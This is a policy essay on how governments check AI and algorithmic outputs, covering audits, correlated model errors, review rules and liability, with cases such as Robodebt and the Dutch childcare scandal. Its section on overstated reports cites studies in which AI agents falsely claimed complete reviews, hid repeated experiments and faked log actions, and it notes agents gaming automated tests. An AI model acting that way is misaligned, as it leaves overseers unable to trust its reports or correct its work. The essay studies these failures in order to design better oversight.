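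Audit results also go out of date. The supplier may update the model, the legislature may change the benefit, or a recession may bring in claimants with different problems. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing repeatedly, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions change. An agency could check 60 outputs a week instead of 3,000 once a year. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, one week's sample would have a 95% chance of including an error. Weekly checks would take much longer to reveal a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

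### Planted errors

Audits measure how often the system is wrong, but the formula also includes the detection rate. A manager can estimate it by planting known errors in the reviewers' work. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 20% and 40%. The manager could also plant unusual but correct outputs to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the system.

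Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If one real file in 500 is wrong and the manager plants one error in every 50 files, a reviewer encounters an error about once every 45 files.

Planting errors to test reviewers takes care. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in collections of files to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They first listed the exact lines a reader would need to see to find each defect. They then confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the defect. An agency that skipped steps like these might blame reviewers for missing an error that the file did not reveal. Any agency that plants errors would also need to remove them all before a letter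 went out.

Managers who test staff by planting errors can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Some of the officials who designed Robodebt honestly believed that averaging income was lawful, despite legal doubts at another department, so they would not have planted an averaged debt. Staff could have been excellent at finding planted typing errors while the scheme raised false debts.

### Choosing which outputs to read

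Staff can choose to read only the outputs that would do the most harm if wrong. Suppose 20,000 of the million decisions are like the high-stakes case in the table and the rest like the ordinary one. Reading only those 20,000 produces a net benefit of about $1 million, while reading all million produces a net loss of about $65 million. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic, so the average harm is a poor guide to where checking is worthwhile.

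The amount of money at stake doesn't always show how much harm a decision can do. A demand for $1,900 that is a nuisance to one person can lead to another's eviction. If staff read only the files with large sums, they may mostly be checking decisions about people who can afford to lose the money. The agency would do better to ask claimants whether they are behind on rent, or to let them request a check before it collects anything.

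An agency can also have staff read the outputs the system is least confident in. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and even a well-calibrated system may not be. A model that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence does not help staff choose which cases to read. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on a broader set of research tasks, where some of the newest models had become worse at it.

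Reviewing only the outputs that a system marks as uncertain misses the errors it rates as certain. A fixed-rule program like Michigan's MiDAS may not report uncertainty at all. The agency should also check a random sample of the outputs rated as certain, because errors among them could otherwise go unnoticed.

### A second model

Having another AI model check each output costs very little. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.64% of cases.

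In practice, models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

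In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models that judged which of two answers was better. They measured the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models are always wrong together. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ provides roughly as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two styles of instruction. Its average correlation was 0.21, so it provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

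Shared errors became a bigger problem as models improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. With an error rate of 8% and that correlation, a second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors and catch about 40%. If their errors were independent, it would catch 92%.

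Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent evidence but not necessarily better decisions. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three best models was right 93.3% of the time on the same questions, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of system for grading work and found that the errors of the two were correlated.

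A second model can still be useful. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a person should look at the case. A second model can also find real faults. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. AI reviewers of the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and the experts rejected both of the agents' papers. An agency that uses a second model therefore also needs somebody with the authority to act on its objections.

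Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it appears. Catalini and colleagues warn that having AI verify AI creates "false confidence", and the measurements support them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find which mistakes the models share. An agency could use its own audited files as those cases.

### Reports that overstate the work

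All these methods become less effective if a system learns to produce work that looks right to reviewers. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 AI models to review collections of files for tasks such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its final report was misleading because it falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

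Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned the reader. A manager who preferred confident reports would have favored the agents that made false claims over those that gave this warning.

These rates come from five demanding tasks and would probably be lower for a short letter. The tests also used models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which now have successors. But the files all fit within what each model could process at once, so the agents could have read them. Delegating parts of the job to other agents led the agents to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

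In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found the same problem in research. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments, so random variation could make a useless method look better. One model wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repetitions only in passing. The other model's report left them out. People had to check every result to find that the better method achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

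Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. If the people or programs that grade a model's work can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, they reward both, and they may give a lower score to a model that reports a gap. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for an earlier model's false claims and then rewarded a model for reporting that it could not do impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

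For an official, a well-written summary is therefore poor evidence that the system did the work. If training has mostly removed the errors that reviewers notice, an error rate inferred from their approvals will also be too low. Comparing the summary with a log of which files the system opened is safer, but even that can fail. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents expected a grader to read their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained faked actions. The agency should keep the log where the system cannot edit it.

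### Links to sources and automatic tests

An agency can also speed up checking by linking each sentence in a draft to the passage it relies on. A caseworker can then compare the two in seconds instead of searching a file for ten minutes. This lowers c and probably raises d. However, a sentence that its passage doesn't support will still get through if nobody opens the link, and the links can't reveal what the draft left out.

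A computer can check some outputs without human review. It can compare a debt with the payslips on file, reject a fraud finding if nobody notified the claimant, or confirm that a quotation appears in its source. Suppose such a test costs $0.50, catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects one right output in 10,000. In the rare-error case, the test produces $9 of benefit for about $1, while human review cost $69.90 for a benefit of $3. An agency therefore has little excuse for omitting such a test, even when errors are this rare.

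These tests only cover conditions that somebody wrote down, so a computer that repeated Robodebt's averaging would have confirmed every false debt. An AI agent might also pass a test while defeating its purpose, for example by attaching an irrelevant payslip when the test only checks that a payslip is attached. People therefore still have to compare the tests with the law and review some complete cases.

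### Rights that have no price

Some duties to the person affected do not depend on how rare errors are or how much checking costs. A state that accuses someone of fraud has to tell them, give reasons and listen to their answer, even if its system is right 99.8% of the time. A police officer needs evidence that a particular person committed a crime, however much it costs to collect.

People can also reasonably object to putting a price on these rights. Notice matters even to someone who owes the money, because it gives them a chance to respond. The formula adds up gains and losses across people, so small savings for a million taxpayers can outweigh one family's eviction. If L includes only money, a low-wage worker loses less from a night in jail than a banker does, so under the formula, officials should take more care before arresting the banker.

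Under American constitutional law, courts consider costs when they decide what procedure someone is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man's disability benefits were stopped before he had a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court considered his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake, the probable value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. These factors closely resemble L, p, d and c. The court decided that the hearing could come later, reasoning that the benefit of another safeguard "may be outweighed by the cost" (quoted by Annenberg Classroom).

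But the court was weighing the cost of an earlier hearing, not deciding whether he should have one at all. The objection is therefore right that an agency cannot skip notice, reasons or evidence just because its error rate is low. Above that minimum, the agency still has to decide how many routine calculations its staff should repeat, because repeating them leaves less time to answer claimants. Michigan's unemployment agency left most calls about its fraud letters unanswered, and it would probably have found more of its mistakes by answering those calls than by paying people to approve the computer's findings.

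## Rules that prescribe a check, and proposals for sharing responsibility

A caseworker who signs a false demand usually learns how much checking the law expected only after someone sues. Some statutes and policies try to settle this in advance by specifying what officials should do with an AI system's output. Their requirements differ widely, and the differences can be illustrated with the £1,900 benefit demand that a system miscalculated while the correct payslips were in the file.

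| What the rule requires | What it means for the £1,900 demand | What would prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A person present | Someone approves the demand before it goes out | A recorded approval |
| A competent person with authority | A trained caseworker considers the demand and is free to reject it | Training records, and how often staff reject demands |
| A specific corroborating step | The caseworker compares the demand with the payslips | A log showing that the caseworker opened them |
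| Evidence that review works | The office has measured how many wrong demands its staff catch | Test results |

Only the rule about payslips would almost certainly have stopped this demand. Under a rule requiring evidence, the office would have learned how often its staff missed such errors, and might then have adopted the payslip rule. Yet most governments have written rules that require a person, or a competent person, to check the output without specifying what to compare it with.

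### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

British data protection law used to restrict significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations automate most such decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026) lists the safeguards in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. They have applied since 5 February 2026 and give people the right to learn about the decision, comment on it, have a human step in and challenge the outcome.

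None of these rights applies if there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not fully define the phrase. Whoever applies it must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

A caseworker who approves the £1,900 demand without thinking is not meaningfully involved, so the claimant should keep the rights. But the agency is the first to judge whether its own review was meaningful, and the claimant may not know that the caseworker spent five seconds on the file. If the agency calls the review meaningful, it owes the claimant less information, which makes a wrong judgment harder to discover. The data protection regulator could help by specifying in guidance what an agency must record.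 ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from March to May.

Huq would fill part of this gap with the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more they rely on the output. This extension is sensible, because a caseworker who cannot test a statistical model can still ask whether anyone has. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested that judges may also need a stricter standard of review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough, but that standard leaves agencies so much freedom that one with a thin test report might well meet it.

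### Competent reviewers in the EU and North America

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and migration, to design them so that a person can understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even a well-trained caseworker arguably lacks that support if they have a target of forty files an hour. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

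These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how suppliers can comply. In the meantime, organisations have only a weaker duty to support their staff's "AI literacy".

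The delay is reasonable for suppliers, who cannot easily build a compliant system before anyone knows what compliance involves. It is harder to justify for Article 26, because an agency does not need a technical standard to give a trained person enough time to check the system's advice and the authority to reject it.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to apply stricter checks to systems with higher stakes. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also test for errors and bias before launch, monitor the results and, above the lowest level, have qualified experts review the system. The directive covers tools that assist officials as well as tools that replace them, so a department cannot avoid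 it by having an official sign off on the system's output. But the department scores its own system, and the directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions whether or not anyone has shown that this improves them.

The White House budget office's 2025 memo M-25-21 tells agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must also train and assess the people who operate it. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

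The instruction to assess operators comes closest to requiring evidence that review works. But it does not specify what the assessment must involve, and a quiz about the software would probably satisfy it. The memo also does not cover tools whose output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Because it is an instruction from the White House to agencies, a person harmed by an unchecked output generally cannot sue under it.

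### Checks on face matches

Rules on facial recognition are the most specific. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a trained reviewer accepts a close lookalike 30% of the time. If two reviewers erred independently, both would accept it only 9% of the time. But they compare the same two photographs, and the same resemblance can mislead both, so the true figure is between 9% and 30%. Detroit might have met this rule in Porcha Woodruff's case, where two people confirmed the mistaken match. A second reviewer is most useful when given different information, such as a suspect's height or whereabouts.

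The Act also lets EU countries drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if their law treats it as disproportionate. Mistakes in these fields are the most likely to lead to someone's detention. The exception does not cover Article 26's rule that police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded images.

American "lead only" policies have the same aim, and some states have written that aim into law. Washington State, as Green notes, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review", a phrase that does not specify what the review must involve. Under Maryland's statute, in force since October 2024, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause and must be supported by additional evidence that police obtained independently.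 A defence lawyer could argue that a line-up built around the match is not independent evidence.

Detroit's rule leaves less room for that dispute. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested, the city agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Officers need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used face matches to obtain a warrant. This is the best of the rules on face matches because it rules out the weak form of corroboration that officers would otherwise use. An officer can follow it without understanding similarity scores, and a judge can enforce it.

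### Australia's reforms and two law commissions

Australia's government accepted all 56 recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, at least in principle, according to Gallagher and colleagues. Acceptance in principle does not by itself change what officials have to do. One recommendation was for a legal framework under which agencies would explain their automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Another was for a body to audit such decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

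From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require government agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, even when a program only provides substantial help.

These reforms rely on outsiders to notice faults. That would have suited Robodebt, since academics and welfare lawyers recognised the problem with averaging once they understood the method. It is less promising for a machine-learning score, because the public cannot identify a flaw from a list of the input data.

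England may eventually get a more general statute. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls a coherent framework for automated public decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law". It notes that basic questions remain unanswered, including whether an agency may use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. The project will begin by identifying important government systems and the legal barriers they face. It could end in an overarching framework, separate reforms for particular departments or only a guide to good practice.

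The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026, so legislation is probably years off. The Commission has paused a related project on administrative review, in which an agency reconsiders its own decision. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) notes that such reviews settle many more benefit and immigration claims than courts and tribunals do. Better internal reviews might help most people harmed by a wrong AI output more than a new ground for going to court would.

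New Zealand began a similar project in April 2026. Its Law Commission warns in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) that unclear law can expose the state to liability and make agencies needlessly cautious. The project's terms of reference cover systems that only recommend a decision to a human. That scope is wise because in most of the cases described so far, a person could have stopped the harm but didn't.

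### The moral crumple zone

A rule that requires a human check also determines whom people will blame when the check fails. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the operator of an automated system as a possible "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human can take the blame when a system fails, even with little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

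One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. An indicator light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling. The control panel's information was misleading and the operators' training had not prepared them for it, but early accounts emphasised their mistake.

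The Horizon scandal fits Elish's idea well. Sub-postmasters were nearest to the software, and the Post Office treated the software's errors as their theft or carelessness. Robodebt fits less well, because the inquiries concentrated on senior officials and ministers rather than on the staff who sent the letters. In Michigan, the claimants did sue individual employees, but immunity protected those employees. Much of the loss in these cases fell on the people the systems had wrongly accused, who were even less able to prevent the errors than the operators.

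The idea can also excuse people too readily. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found serious failings in the software and in Uber's safety practices, and found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. Both deserved some blame, since watching the road was Vasquez's whole job and Uber had made it likely that a bored driver would stop doing it.

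It is reasonable to hold an official responsible for missing an error if their job gave them the time, information and authority to catch it. Otherwise, their signature should count as evidence against the agency that designed the job.

### Green's institutional oversight

Green draws a similar conclusion from his evidence that human reviewers are unreliable. He proposes moving the main check to an earlier stage, which he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the task. It would also have to produce evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works. If the evidence is missing, or the tool violates fundamental rights, the agency could not use it, even with a human in the loop. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for public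 review and approval.

Green's proposal could well have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to explain in public that it planned to average the income of people who did not reply. The proposal also places the duty on the people who choose the system, who can demand tests that a caseworker cannot perform.

The main difficulty is that Green holds algorithms to a higher standard of proof than governments apply to the people who decide now. If a new system makes 50 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than caseworkers do, and an office decides 100,000 cases a year, each year of waiting for approval results in about 5,000 additional errors. The people harmed by those errors are unlikely to take part in the public review because they will not know that the system would have treated them correctly. A sensible version of the proposal would compare the system with the existing process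 and allow a limited trial before full approval.

Public review is also unlikely to find faults that appear only in use. Citizens reading about a fraud system could object to wage averaging, but not to a later update that reads dates in the wrong order. Approval therefore has to expire or depend on continuing audits, because an old approval could otherwise serve as an excuse, as a human signature does now.

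### A safe harbour for tested procedures

Another proposal would give a safe harbour to officials who follow practices their agency has shown to work. A safe harbour frees someone from liability if they meet stated conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018, which gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme follows a recognised standard.

For the benefits office, the procedure might be to compare each demand with the payslips, phone the employer if the two don't match, and ask the claimant about casual work. Before relying on this procedure, the office plants 200 false debts in ordinary files. Staff who follow the procedure catch 180 of them. After that, a caseworker who follows it would not be personally liable for an error that gets through. This is fairer than a good-faith clause, which may protect someone who did nothing but trust the computer.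 It also gives the agency a reason to run the test, since its staff will want the protection.

Supporters can point to evidence that the threat of being sued makes professionals wasteful. Soldiers on active duty in the United States could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families could. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study to estimate that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Officials who fear blame might similarly repeat checks that catch nothing, or refuse to use a system that is more accurate than they are.

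But many officials already face little financial risk. The law professor Joanna Schwartz collected figures from 81 American police forces for 2006 to 2011 and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that claimants recovered in civil rights cases. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A safe harbour could still spare officials the stress and possible career damage of a lawsuit, but the risk of financial ruin is a poor argument for one.

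A more serious problem is that officials who are protected for following a procedure have little reason to act on a warning that the procedure does not mention. Robodebt's staff followed their procedure. The protection should therefore end when an official has clear evidence that an output is wrong, as Officer Jager allegedly had when Jason Killinger showed him identity papers. This exception brings back some of the disputes about knowledge that a safe harbour is meant to avoid, but they would at least concern one document in one file rather than what a whole department understood.

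A safe harbour should not extend to the agency. In the example, the procedure still misses 20 of every 200 false debts. If following the tested procedure also protected the agency, the victims of those errors would get no compensation.

### Making suppliers answer

The British MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights complain in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their products. They want responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm, and call for an AI bill and a new regulator. Their 20 recommendations, which do not bind the government, include due diligence duties for developers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

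Product liability would make a supplier pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Britain's current statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear how far it covers software. The Law Commission is consulting on reform until 14 January 2027. Its October 2026 consultation paper, *Product liability*, covers questions such as how a claimant can prove a defect in technology that is too opaque to inspect. The EU has already revised its law through a 2024 directive that expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

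Both laws would be of little help to most of the people in this story. Product liability mainly compensates for death, injury and property damage. A false debt or a wrongly refused benefit causes financial loss, which both the British statute and the EU directive largely exclude. A claimant who became ill because of the demand would have a better chance of compensation than one who only lost money.

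Supplier liability can also hold a supplier responsible for a harmful choice its customer made. Australia's government chose to average incomes, so a supplier who programmed the calculation correctly would have delivered what the government ordered. In Michigan, the consultancy CSG recommended telling people that the questionnaire was about fraud, and the agency rejected the advice. If suppliers had to pay for such decisions, agencies would have less reason to make them carefully.

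The committee's principle still works when applied to each fault separately. A company that sells face-matching software can measure how often the software returns innocent people as matches, and is best placed to disclose that figure. The police department decides whether to arrest somebody on a match. A public contract could therefore make the supplier responsible for the accuracy it promised and for reporting known faults, and the agency responsible for how it used the system. The victim should not have to work out how responsibility is divided between them before being compensated.

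### Agency liability without proof of fault

The simplest way to spare the victim that dispute is to make the agency pay whenever its wrong decision causes harm, even if nobody was careless. Spanish law already makes public bodies liable in principle for harm from the "normal or abnormal" working of public services, if the injured person had no legal duty to bear it. Spanish courts have applied this more narrowly than its wording suggests. In medical cases, they usually ask whether the treatment met professional standards, which makes liability depend on fault again.

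No-fault liability corrects a flaw in negligence law, which can let an agency that takes every worthwhile precaution leave the remaining losses with its victims. The office in the earlier example makes a million decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong and cost $5,000 each. Under a no-fault rule, it would owe $10 million. An automatic test that costs $500,000 and catches 90% of the errors would save it $9 million in compensation. The office would therefore have a financial reason to adopt the test, but not to pay for human reviewers who sign off without catching errors.

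The incentive to test depends on victims being paid. If only one victim in twenty claims, the office owes $500,000, and the test costs more than the $450,000 it saves. This is a realistic worry, since only about 6% of those affected by Michigan's fraud findings shared in the court settlement. An agency that discovers an error should therefore have to find everyone else affected by the error and pay them without waiting for claims.

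Even then, deterrence may be weak. Damages reduce a company's profit, but an agency pays them with public money. If the payment comes from a central fund, the managers who bought the system may not notice it. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes rather than to costs, so making them pay need not change how they behave. Charging compensation to the responsible unit's budget would help somewhat, but a benefits office with a smaller budget may answer fewer calls, leaving its other claimants with worse service.

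A no-fault rule also has to define a wrong decision. This is easy for a debt nobody owed or the arrest of the wrong person, but much harder for one person's risk score, which later events cannot prove wrong. The rule could cover only decisions that later evidence disproves, but that would help someone falsely accused of fraud and not someone kept in prison longer because of a risk score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

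The Netherlands has attempted compensation on a larger scale than any other government in these cases. Its tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and could later reclaim it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported the following year that the staff reviewing these files received no information about why the files had scored so highly.

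The model was only one way parents came under suspicion. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the authority suspected their childcare agency of fraud. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could then cost a family the entire year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Better verification of the scores would therefore have protected some families, but not those whose minor mistakes led to a ruinous penalty that the courts considered lawful.

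At the end of 2020 the government promised each affected parent €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. The total budget has since grown towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is at most just under €300,000 for each of the more than 40,000 recognised parents, though the budget also covers their children, their debts and the cost of running the scheme.

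The flat payment was relatively quick to calculate, but working out the additional losses has taken far longer. According to the government's report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), nearly all the comprehensive assessments of parents' cases were already complete, and an online route for further claims had opened the previous winter.

Parents who use that route can expect an offer in about a month, but four out of five choose a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and then sets an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 for the government to make all its offers by the end of 2027. That target implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 cases, which would take SGH until about the middle of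 2029 at its current rate. Moinat's *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a set of questions put to the government in September, gives the wait before SGH takes up a claim as 180 days.

The parents' preference for SGH is understandable. Many spent years sending documents to an authority that did not believe them, and may not want to list their losses on another government form. Speed should therefore not be a scheme's only aim. But the delay does show the limits of liability without fault. The Dutch state had already accepted that it did wrong, so parents do not have to prove carelessness. They are waiting for someone to decide how far the false debt caused a divorce, an illness or a lost career, and removing the need to prove fault does not make that decision easier. Fixed sums for common losses, with an individual assessment only for those who want more,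 would probably reach people sooner.

The range of victims is still growing. In their parliamentary questions of 3 December, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a court ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

Politicians bore the consequences more than officials did. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019 and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to lead the next one. The finance ministry had reported its own tax authority to prosecutors for possible discrimination and extortion. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to pursue the case because they considered the authority immune as part of the state and saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes.

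In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser in the benefits department and now the junior minister in charge of the compensation, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

It is hard to know how much the payments have deterred other agencies. The Dutch student grants agency used a risk profile to choose students for fraud checks until 2023, more than two years after the cabinet fell. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students and to those who lived near their parents, which indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. In 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students. The agency did look for evidence beyond the score, since it sent inspectors to students' homes before accusing anyone. But it mainly inspected students the profile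 had selected, and for years nobody compared them with a random sample.
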